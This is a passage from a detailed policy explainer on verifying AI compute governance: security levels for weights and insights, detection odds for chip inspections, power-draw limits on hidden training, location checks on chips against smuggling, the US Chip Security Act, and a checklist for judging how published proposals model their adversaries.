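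*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's scheme from model weights to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It defines five "insight security levels", matched to the same five grades of attacker, and identifies 44 methods of attack. An insight may be short enough to pass on in conversation, unlike weights, which are very large files that a company can keep on a few machines. The main defense is therefore compartmentalization, which limits how many people know the whole of anything.

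An insight level supplements a suitable level for the weights, but the two can differ. A company might keep its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers want the weights more. So a claim that a company "is at SL4" is incomplete unless it specifies both the asset and the attacker.

### Company policies and the EU Code

Some AI developers use security levels in their catastrophic risk policies to decide how much security a more dangerous model needs. The policies and their levels change often. Nevo observed in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security benchmark for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism.

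Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its industry recommendations include "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could significantly help moderately resourced teams of experts make new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that level alone. Its own plan for the second group of models includes ambitious security research but doesn't specify a RAND level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that if competitors don't match some of the costly commitments, Anthropic could fall behind, which the company thinks would be bad for safety.

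Under the policy, the security level also depends on governance. Anthropic would calibrate security to the strongest plausible attackers who aren't subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime, because those inside the regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats. An effective agreement would lower the level everyone needs, but somebody would first have to verify the agreement, using mechanisms that need security levels of their own.

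Anthropic's recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the SL5 draft, which came out a month later. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but Thiergart and colleagues list an AI company close to that point as a primary use case for SL5. RAND designed SL4 to stop the routine operations of leading states, so it is too low if such a model would lead a state to launch one of its few top-priority operations.

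The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks developers of the most capable models to write a "security goal" that identifies the attackers their protections should stop. Under the code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, the goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The code doesn't assign a numbered security level, and each developer decides whether to expect attacks from a state, so two signatories can reach different answers.

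### When the suspect runs the site

RAND wrote its measures for AI companies to carry out on their own premises. When a regulator suspects the company itself, the regulator may be no safer even if the company has every measure in place, so someone other than the company needs to be in charge of each one.

| Measure in the SL benchmarks or the SL5 draft | Problem when the owner is the suspect | Possible replacement |
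|---|---|---|
| Guards control who enters | The guards work for the suspect | The verifier controls access to its own devices, or seals them |
| The company logs access to sensitive systems | The suspect can edit the logs | The device signs its records and sends them to the verifier |
| The company vets its staff | It may select people who will keep the secret | The verifier vets inspectors, and the law protects whistleblowers |
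| A hired team tests the defenses | The team reports to the suspect | Outside testers attack the device with the owner's level of access |
| Two authorized people are always present | Both are the suspect's employees | One person comes from each side |
| Two encryption devices come from different suppliers | The suspect chooses both suppliers | Each side chooses one |

The list of attacks needs rewriting too. Phishing, stolen passwords and armed break-ins come off it, because an owner has no use for them. Breaking into protected hardware, planting backdoors in products and bribing insiders on the verifier's side remain. The designer has to add the owner's options from the compute-counter tree, such as secretly joined clusters.

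RAND's feasibility scores would also need redoing. Each combines the chance that a weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to take the risk. An owner has better access than an outside thief but may have more to lose, so the scores could rise or fall. RAND warns that protecting weights is much harder in a country whose intelligence services use the power of the state against organizations at home. A treaty verifier would have to assume these conditions at every site it inspects in the other country.

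The levels apply almost unchanged to sites that the verifier runs. A regulator that authorizes chips must store the signing keys, and at that site the regulator is the defender and the chip owner is an outside attacker. Cankaya and colleagues' traffic gateway needs a facility that reruns the prover's work and therefore must hold the prover's model. The prover will want the facility to protect the model at least as well as the prover does. Between leading states that could mean SL5, so the difficulty of reaching SL5 may limit verification even if every device on the chips works.

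Some governance proposals already contain parts of a security level for the mechanism itself. Scher and Thiergart specify an attacker, Petrie and Aarne specify features of the enclosure, and CNAS matches types of hardware to how hostile the setting is. Combining these parts would give an attacker, the requirements that follow from that attacker, and a test for each requirement.

This example for the compute counter uses illustrative numbers. The attacker is the company from the earlier adversary statement, which must falsify the count on 15,000 of its 20,000 chips and won't accept more than a 5% chance of detection.

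Under this security level, a laboratory that the operator didn't choose attacks sample chips with the company's budget of $10 million and a year to work, and finds no way of physically altering a counter that inspectors would miss more than 90% of the time. Inspectors examine ten randomly chosen chips a year and look for undeclared connections between clusters twice a year. A chip stops working when its firmware is more than 60 days out of date. Undeclared chips are out of scope and are the responsibility of the chip registry. The level expires in December 2027.

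The number of inspections needed depends on how many chips the attacker must alter and how much risk of exposure it will accept. Three-quarters of the chips must be altered, and inspectors notice an altered chip at least 10% of the time, so each random inspection has at least a 7.5% chance of exposing the scheme. One inspection already exceeds the company's 5% limit, and ten give a 54% chance, which leaves room for error in the estimates. If the company needed to alter only 150 chips, ten inspections would have less than a 1% chance of exposing the scheme, and the level would need about 70. A mechanism's level therefore has to be recalculated for each new rule, even if the hardware is identical.

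One laboratory test covers every chip of the same design, so it is less expensive than it looks. The expiry date is needed because AI tools are making firmware flaws cheaper to find, which weakens the third requirement before the others.

### How levels mislead

Companies have an interest in claiming to meet a security level. RAND says its benchmarks are not a compliance regime, so no official body can confirm or reject a company's claim to be at SL3. Under the SL5 draft, a site's own chief security officer or security manager can accredit the site. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

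Regulators in other dangerous industries don't usually take an organization's word for its own security. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US compliance regimes, in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement, and that security gaps are more common where one of these is weak. Their strictest option for AI developers includes audits, in-person inspections and government penetration tests. They expect it to achieve the most security and to cost the industry the most. They rate self-regulation low on both security and compliance. The case for outside assessment is even stronger for a governance mechanism, because the party claiming that the mechanism meets a security level may be the one that wants to defeat it.

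Someone who hears that a company has "level 3 security" learns almost nothing about whom it can keep out, because at least four unrelated schemes in the documents above have a "level 3". RAND's SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Its SL4 benchmark requires level 3 of SLSA, a framework for the security of software supply chains, and the SL5 draft requires FIPS Level 3 for encryption devices. Anthropic's ASL-3 is a set of safeguards for models above a certain level of danger.

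The attacker a security level covers can even change while the level's name stays the same. At first, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025, the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic published the change and described it as minor. But if a regulator had written "ASL-3" into a rule, the change would have weakened the rule without anyone amending its text. It would be safer to name the attacker in the rule, or at least the version and date of the standard.

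A defender can complete a checklist and still leave one branch of the attack tree open. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another, citing a well-defended company that has a second, less secure copy of its weights. Similarly, in the compute-counter tree, an operator could put all 10,000 counters inside FIPS Level 4 enclosures and pass every laboratory test, but secretly joining the clusters would still cost $4 million.

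Readers could make the same mistake with the SL5 draft. Its 43 controls, in ten families, are the ones that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings, chip features and staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues left most ordinary security controls for later versions, so a company that met all 43 would still fall well short of SL5.

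## How the feasibility verdict changes with the adversary

A feasibility verdict is the judgment that a mechanism can or cannot do its job, and published verdicts often leave out the attacker.

### How secure is secure enough?

Petrie and Aarne expect flexHEG to make getting around it a net loss "for most actors in most circumstances", not to withstand every attack. Ansari's standard depends on the adversary. For companies and groups outside government, cheating should cost more than complying. For states, cheating should leave evidence, which might turn up in an inspection, a sample chip that a laboratory cuts open, or a registry that doesn't match the chips on site.

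Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying that surprise inspections under it made secret violations more costly. But the convention has no inspectors of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program for years after joining it.

Whether a protection is secure enough depends on how likely the cheater is to be caught and how much that would hurt. Suppose an operator has tampered with a share *f* of its chips. Inspectors pick *k* chips at random, and when they examine an altered chip they notice the tampering with probability *d*. By the formula for sampling the traffic gateway's records, adjusted for *d*, the chance that they catch at least one altered chip is

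1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)^*k*

For 300 inspections, the formula gives these results:

| Share of chips altered (*f*) | Chance of noticing an altered chip (*d*) | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% |
| 1% | 50% | 78% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% |

The operator's goal largely determines *f*. *d* is harder to estimate, and designers tend to be optimistic about it. Roger Johnston and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years testing tamper-evident seals. Their study *Efficacy of Tamper-Indicating Devices*, which Petrie and Aarne cite, found that people could defeat common seals quickly with simple tools, and that expensive seals were not reliably better. Inspectors were better at detecting tampering when they knew which signs to look for.

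So a seal has no single value of *d*, because *d* depends on both the attacker and the inspector. An inspector might spot half of the chips that a company's technicians had opened in a hurry, but only 5% of those opened by a state laboratory that had practiced on copies. To get back to a 95% chance of catching the state, the inspectors would need about 6,000 inspections instead of 300.

The loss from being caught also has to be large enough to deter cheating. For a cheater who keeps the gain when caught, the deterrence threshold is again the gain divided by the loss. Suppose exposure costs the cheater $1 billion. A chance of detection above 10% deters a company that would gain $100 million, so even the worst row of the table is just enough. Even certain detection would not deter a state that expects to gain $10 billion.

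The cost of the attack also counts, but it changes little at this scale. If the cheapest attack costs $22 million, as in the defended compute-counter tree, the chance of detection needed to deter the company falls from 10% to 7.8%. For the state, the cost is negligible. To deter it, other governments would have to threaten a loss of more than $10 billion, or the verifier would have to raise the alarm early enough to deny the state its gain, and better seals can't do either.

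### What readiness ratings measure

Ansari rates the feasibility of twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from the "technology readiness levels" that engineers use to describe how finished an invention is. *Currently deployable* means a working prototype or product exists. *Near-term* means the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. *Requires R&D* means it is plausible but nobody has built a prototype, and *speculative* means it is only a concept. Each rating reflects the most advanced version on public record.

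A prototype can work perfectly for users who have no reason to fight it. Nine of the twenty mechanisms get two ratings, but usually because they come in an easy and a hard version, and seldom because the users might be hostile. These five show the range:

| Mechanism | Easier case | Harder case | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Currently deployable | Near-term | Customers disguise their work |
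| Remote attestation | Near-term | Requires R&D | A state has physical access to the chip |
| Location tracking | Near-term | Requires R&D | The hardware must strongly resist tampering |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable | Near-term | The verifier must tell AI from other computing |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D | Speculative | Other countries must accept it |

Only the top three rows involve an adversary. For workload classification, Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, and notes that nobody had systematically tested them against evasion. Rahman and Tajdari ran a test of that kind, in which accuracy fell to as little as 6%. Accuracy measured "in cooperative environments" can therefore be far higher than accuracy against an adversary.

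Other mechanisms would also benefit from a second rating but don't have one. Ansari calls physical inspection currently deployable, which is true of sending people to look at a data center. But Ansari also describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI companies, whose top level is meant to catch active deception through short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample chips. The scheme's designers say this level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

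Checking cloud companies' billing records is also currently deployable, and it would reveal a large training run by a customer who made no effort to hide it. But Ansari cites a RAND calculation that someone could have split the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. If those jobs were spread over enough providers, none would look unusual.

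Ansari considers the adversary separately, when grading how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, a bilateral agreement, a multilateral treaty and voluntary self-regulation. For example, Ansari grades billing records as a strong fit for domestic rules and of limited use for a treaty. But these grades combine the hostility of the setting with legal reach and institutional fit, so a low grade could mean either that an attacker would beat the mechanism or that a government would refuse to install it.

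Ansari's main finding from the exercise is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most, such as compute counters on chips and cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature. They would take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. Ansari estimates that chipmaking may become too dispersed for anyone to impose them at some point between about 2032 and 2036, and therefore advises lawmakers not to write rules as if these mechanisms already existed. Lawmakers need to be just as cautious about a mechanism that can already be deployed if the people it is meant to restrain are more hostile than those who have used it so far.

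### Power measurement when the operator controls everything else

A large training run uses a lot of electricity for weeks. Training BLOOM consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 150 kilowatts. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable for coarse detection, but warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and that nobody has published the method's false-alarm rate.

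In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask the harder question of how much computing an operator could do beyond what it declares without a verifier detecting it from a meter on the power supply.

In their threat model, the verifier can trust only the meter and the claim that the declared work took place, which other methods would have to establish. The operator controls everything else, including the programs, data, number format, clock speed and what the chip does when idle.

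The derivation starts from the energy that a chip uses over some period. Let *C* be a number of operations and *r* the energy that each one takes. The total is

*E* = *r*(declared) × *C*(declared) + *r*(hidden) × *C*(hidden) + overhead

The verifier sees only *E*. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The energy per operation isn't fixed. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes less energy than multiplying random numbers. The verifier must therefore accept any total that honest work could explain, up to the declared work done in the most expensive way with the highest plausible overhead.
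2. An operator who does the declared work in the cheapest way, with the lowest overhead, uses less energy than that. The difference is free to spend on hidden work.
3. The amount of hidden work this buys is the spare energy divided by the cost of a hidden operation.
4. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues express the hidden work as a fraction of the chip's full capacity and call it β. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of the capacity, then

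β(*h*) = the smaller of [*h* × (*r*max − *r*min) + *w*] / *r*(hidden) and (1 − *h*) × γ

Here *r*max and *r*min are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, *w* is the uncertainty about overhead spread over the chip's capacity, and γ is how much faster the chip runs the hidden work's number format than the declared one. More declared work hides the other work better but leaves less time for it, so the verifier's worst case is an intermediate amount of declared work.

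They measured these quantities on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. In 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use, the energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25. The number format accounted for most of the variation, a factor of 13.5, and the data for a factor of just under 2. They assume that the verifier can confirm the declared format, which narrows the range to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). Hidden operations in a less precise format cost as little as 0.51 picojoules and run twice as fast. With the measured uncertainty about overhead, 41 watts, the formula becomes

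β(*h*) = the smaller of 2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − *h*)

The two expressions are equal at *h* = 0.42, where β is 1.16. The meter therefore can't rule out that a chip using 42% of its capacity for declared work also did hidden work equal to 116% of its capacity. The hidden share can exceed 100% because capacity is defined by the chip's speed in the declared format, which is slower.

This upper bound assumes the operator has every advantage at once. To find out what a real operator could do, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one cheating. The cheating jobs hid up to 41% of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

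Suppose a site could perform 10²⁷ operations in a year and a treaty bans undeclared training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Kimpson and colleagues leave open whether their results for one chip hold for a whole site. If they do, the operator could hide at least four forbidden runs, and the meter's readings wouldn't be enough to rule out eleven.

They then work out how far extra knowledge or extra assumptions would lower the bound. Each row in this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

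| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| The meter reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| It reruns the declared work on its own chips and knows the operator's clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much energy as two pieces of a real AI model that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was loaded and working for the whole period, never cold | 0.059 |

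At 0.059, the operator of the example site could hide about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the treaty's limit, so the verdict on power measurement changes from no to yes. However, much of the improvement depends on an assumption about the adversary. The operations that use the least energy on the chip multiply zeros and produce nothing of value, so Kimpson and colleagues assume that a cheater would do useful work, which used at least five times as much energy in their tests. That is a reasonable assumption about somebody training a model, but they call their analysis a case study because someone may find useful computing that takes less energy.

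The bound in the top row falls from 1.16 to 0.66 if we assume that the cheater must use the same number format as the declared work, as a developer training a frontier model probably would.

Rerunning the declared work helps only if the verifier can tell what voltage and clock speed the chip ran at, and no verifier can do that now. Energy per operation changes with voltage, which changes with clock speed, and a power meter measures neither. Without that information, the bound stays at about 1 even if the verifier reruns everything. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, but they haven't tried it.

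Most of the measurements' weaknesses favor the verifier. They cover only one type of chip and rely on its own energy counter instead of an external meter. An external meter would also record cooling and power conversion, which would add to the uncertainty. The clock speed stayed within 3% during the measurements of declared work, but a real operator could change it to make undeclared work easier to hide.

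This is consistent with Ansari's rating. A power meter can show that a large computing site exists, which is partly why Ansari considers power monitoring a strong fit for a treaty. But a meter alone can't show that a state stayed below a compute limit, so the verdict depends on what the monitoring must guarantee as well as on the adversary.

### Locating a chip by timing its reply

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers keep getting around the restrictions. A location check would help the exporter or the government find out whether a chip is still where the buyer said it would be.

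The most promising method of verifying a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond has come from at most 100 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers and can't be in Shenzhen. If the verifier suspects a radio or laser link, which is faster than fiber, the limit rises to 150 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip time. The chip could then be up to 1,500 kilometers away, which still rules out Shenzhen.

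An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so it is hard to make a distant chip seem close to a server. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a chip in Singapore on a bad connection might also take 30 milliseconds. The system therefore needs a server close to each legitimate customer. Ansari, citing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that this would take several dozen servers.

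The timing shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might extract the key and could then use another device to answer for the chip. They propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

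### Which smuggler?

The people who move restricted chips are a varied group. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including through university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also examines the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a Bloomberg report of a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

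Smuggling therefore involves at least two adversaries with different fears. A reseller in Southeast Asia has a business to lose and behaves like a covert adversary. The user in China is mostly beyond the reach of US law and can keep the chip offline. The server then gets no reply, which shows only that the chip is missing. This is a problem for the reseller who signed for the chip but hardly matters to the user.

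IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that timing checks would be harder to fake than GPS and precise enough to help enforce export controls. A version that needs only new software looked feasible, at an estimated cost of under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The software would rely on the chips' existing security features, which are weak against physical attack, so the verdict holds for a smuggler who ships chips without tampering with them, but not for one with a laboratory equipped to attack the hardware.

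A laboratory might not help much with smuggling, however. If each chip has its own key, the keys must be extracted one chip at a time, and by one estimate over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. A firmware flaw that let any chip give false answers would be a much greater danger.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is clearer about its adversary and aim. Jacob Feldgoise, who worked on the report, told Tavenner (2026) in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* that no enforcement could prevent all smuggling, so the goal is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. He said location checks would help by giving investigators leads and making smugglers spend money to get around the checks. Some smugglers might give up, but he thinks it is impossible to know how many.

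The CSET researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and locating a chip remotely by GPS, by its network connection or by the timing of its replies. Only physical inspections and timing checks met all four requirements. The other methods all fell short on security.

In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing system. CSET recommends using a timing system with a small number of physical inspections.

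The inspection formula helps to explain this. Inspectors see a sample, while a timing system can query every chip online. If 100 of 100,000 chips have gone missing and each has even a 50% chance of raising a flag, the system will almost certainly flag at least one. But this assumes that the smugglers have to defeat each chip separately. A flaw that let them defeat every chip would reduce *d* to zero everywhere, however often the server queried them, while an inspector would still see an empty rack. The few inspections that CSET recommends are therefore worth more than their number suggests, because they fail for different reasons than the timing system does.

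### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the original bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with existing techniques.

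The text names an offense but doesn't describe the offender's skill, money or access. It also leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department, and the options suit very different adversaries. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three of them:

| Option | Whom it could catch | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
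| The company attests to the chips' location | A customer who deceives an honest company | A company that lies |
| Inspectors visit the site | A reseller who no longer has the chips | An operator who knows when they are coming |
| The chip answers timed signals | A smuggler without specialist skills | Someone who can extract keys or exploit a firmware flaw |

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. An operator with enough warning can rearrange what the auditors will see. This pushes *d* in the inspection formula toward zero, so a larger sample won't help.

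The debate about feasibility has mostly not specified an adversary. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America says that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Both statements could be true, because Nvidia can probably write software that times a chip's replies, but nobody has shown that the software would withstand a determined attacker with physical access to the chip.

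Supporters reply, according to AI Frontiers, that imperfect checks would still help regulators spot suspicious activity and direct their limited resources. This "secure enough" argument is convincing when the adversary is a reseller, but it depends on someone following up the leads. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls as extremely short of resources, and CSIS asks whether technical controls can make up for weak institutions.

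Other critics object to the guarantee itself. Hoefer argued in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Tech Policy Press, May 2025) that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A location check can't distinguish these cases, so the intermediary passes it without moving or altering anything. Regulators would also need to check who uses the chips.

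Chip buyers have their own threat model, in which the manufacturer and the US government are the adversaries. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

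The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in its publication *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids such features. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and a foreign buyer would have to trust that it hadn't.

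The clause also limits what the law can achieve. IAPS's researchers have described "region locking", which would disable a chip that can't prove its location. Without a measure like this, the mechanism can detect smuggling but can't stop anyone from using a smuggled chip. For data centers that stay offline for security reasons, CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits instead, but audits bring back the problem of advance warning.

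The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. It is one of three chip bills that lawmakers want to attach to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to include them. On December 7, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the package, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). If the bill passes with the March wording, the Commerce Department will have a year to choose among the mechanisms, and that choice will determine which smugglers the law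 can catch.

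## Checking what published proposals include and leave out

Gaps like the missing adversary in the Chip Security Act can start in the research literature, years before a mechanism appears in a bill. A reviewer can look for them by asking the same seven questions about every proposal.

### Seven questions

1. *Do the authors state a guarantee?* Try to describe an event that would prove the mechanism had failed. "A secret training run of 10²⁶ operations that goes unnoticed for a month" is such an event. "Poor visibility into AI development" is not.
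2. *Do they name the adversary and its capabilities?* A "sophisticated actor" could be a reseller with a good lawyer or a state with a chip laboratory. Look for people, money, time, access and fear of discovery.
3. *Do they list their assumptions?* Authors often mention the most important ones in passing, in a sentence that begins "we assume" or "once the chips are registered".
4. *Do they list the attacks and estimate what each would cost?* Rough figures are enough if they show which attack is cheapest.
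5. *Do they set a security level?* This means naming the strongest attacker the mechanism must withstand and a test that would show whether it does.
6. *Does the verdict mention the adversary?* Check the abstract and the conclusion, because those are the parts people quote.
7. *Do they explain what happens when somebody finds cheating?* Someone has to decide whether an anomaly is a violation, and the violator has to lose something. Otherwise detection deters nobody.

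An acknowledged gap is much less harmful than an unstated one, because the reader knows to look elsewhere for the answer. Adding up the yes answers into a score would be misleading, since a long list of attacks is of little use if nobody knows what the attackers are trying to break. A quick way to start is to search the text for "secure", "robust", "feasible" and "tamper-proof" and ask "against whom?" each time.

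### Four papers compared

The comparison below covers four papers with different purposes. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a monitoring system. Sastry and colleagues surveyed what governments could do by controlling compute. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted other people's proposals and asked at what scale enforcement would break down. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogued ways to check compliance with a ban on certain kinds of research. A design should contain more security detail than a survey, so the comparison helps separate reasonable omissions from worrying ones.

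This check can't show how common any omission is, because the four papers are not a random sample. They also come from a small circle of researchers. Shavit commented on a draft of the survey, and Koopmanschap and Barten build on a draft treaty that Scher wrote with colleagues in 2025, which Scher's paper also uses.

| Question | Shavit | Sastry and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten | Scher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
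| Guarantee | Yes, with a probability of detection | No single one; the mechanisms are "illustrative" | In outline; the compute limit is left open | No; the choice of research to ban is left open |
| Adversary | A "covert adversary"; also state hackers | "An untrustworthy actor" who has the chip | An operator who hides a site; no resources given | Three named actors; no budgets or headcounts |
| Assumptions | Yes; supply-chain attacks are out of scope | Several, spread through the text | Yes, in a list of limitations | Yes, such as that authorities have located most chips |
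| Attacks | Ways to evade the checks; no costed tree | Ways to evade controls; security details omitted on purpose | Ways to hide a site; no costs | Weaknesses of some mechanisms; no costs |
| Security level | Tamper evidence and inspection; no grade | None | None | None |
| Verdict | Depends on unfinished proof methods | "Unproven" against anyone | One for open sites, another for hidden ones | An informal ranking that partly reflects the three actors |
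| Response to cheating | Left to governments | Penalties and reduced access to chips | "Not specified" | Left to each state, possibly with prison sentences |

None of the four estimates the cost of an attack, and no two describe the adversary in the same way.

### The most complete threat model

Shavit comes closest to answering all seven questions. (Chinchilla was a language model built by DeepMind.) The aim is to give governments high confidence that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run. The system works in four steps:

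1. Firmware on each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and records a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps enough records of each training run to show how those weights came about.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of the chips, and the developer has to prove that the snapshots came from a run that obeyed the rules.
4. Authorities track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked ones.

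This design is suited to countering a covert adversary because a large run leaves traces on many chips, and the developer doesn't know which ones inspectors will choose. If a forbidden run uses 10% of an operator's chips, a random sample of 44 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Shavit combines tamper evidence with inspections, so the chips don't have to resist every attack.

Two parts of the design are weak against a state. The first is the proofs in step 3, which are unfinished. According to Ansari, Shavit considers zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a claim without revealing anything else, too slow at this scale. Shavit proposes that both sides run the checks on a neutral cluster they both trust, and leaves provably secure and efficient methods to later research.

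Shavit also excludes supply-chain attacks. This is reasonable for one paper, but a government that used the design for a treaty would need someone else to address the backdoors that Ansari fears most from a state.

Scher and Thiergart's MIRI catalogue specifies an OC5 attacker with physical access to the chips, which is a fuller description of the adversary than any of the four papers in the table gives. But Koopmanschap and Barten count up to a hundred separate policies in the catalogue, and a single description of the attacker doesn't show which of them would withstand that attacker. Someone would have to work out the cheapest attack on each policy.

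Baker and colleagues specify the guarantee better, dividing it into separate claims that a verifier has to establish. They conclude that states could eventually verify an agreement with six kinds of measures, from security features in chips to whistleblower programs, but warn that many of the tools have yet to be built or stress-tested. Their conclusion is about when verification could work, so a reader still has to ask which cheater could defeat several of the measures at once. For example, three of the six depend on people, so a state that frightens its staff into silence would weaken all three.

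### A guarantee without a number

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed specify a compute limit. The other four focus on verification methods and leave the limit open. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave it open so that their analysis can apply to any limit.

This makes it hard to judge whether detection works, because the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The table below converts the limits into numbers of chips, using the earlier figure of about 15,000 H100s running for a year to reach 10²⁶ operations. The last column uses Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what a satellite could see if nobody disguised the site.

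| Ban on training above | Proposed by | H100s needed for a year | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 150 | Almost nothing; 100 chips fit in a shipping container |
| 10²⁵ operations | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1,500 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁷ operations | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 150,000 | A large and conspicuous data center |

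Satellites could be used for much of the enforcement of the 10²⁷ limit but almost none of the enforcement of the 10²⁴ limit. A reviewer who asked only whether data centers are detectable would miss this difference.

The stricter treaty is meant to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, so it would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s. Even this threshold may be too high to catch research. Scher cites Barnett's finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s, or the equivalent, to develop. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". Testing whether an idea still works at a large scale takes more compute and is easier to notice.

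### What "How to Catch a GPU" leaves out

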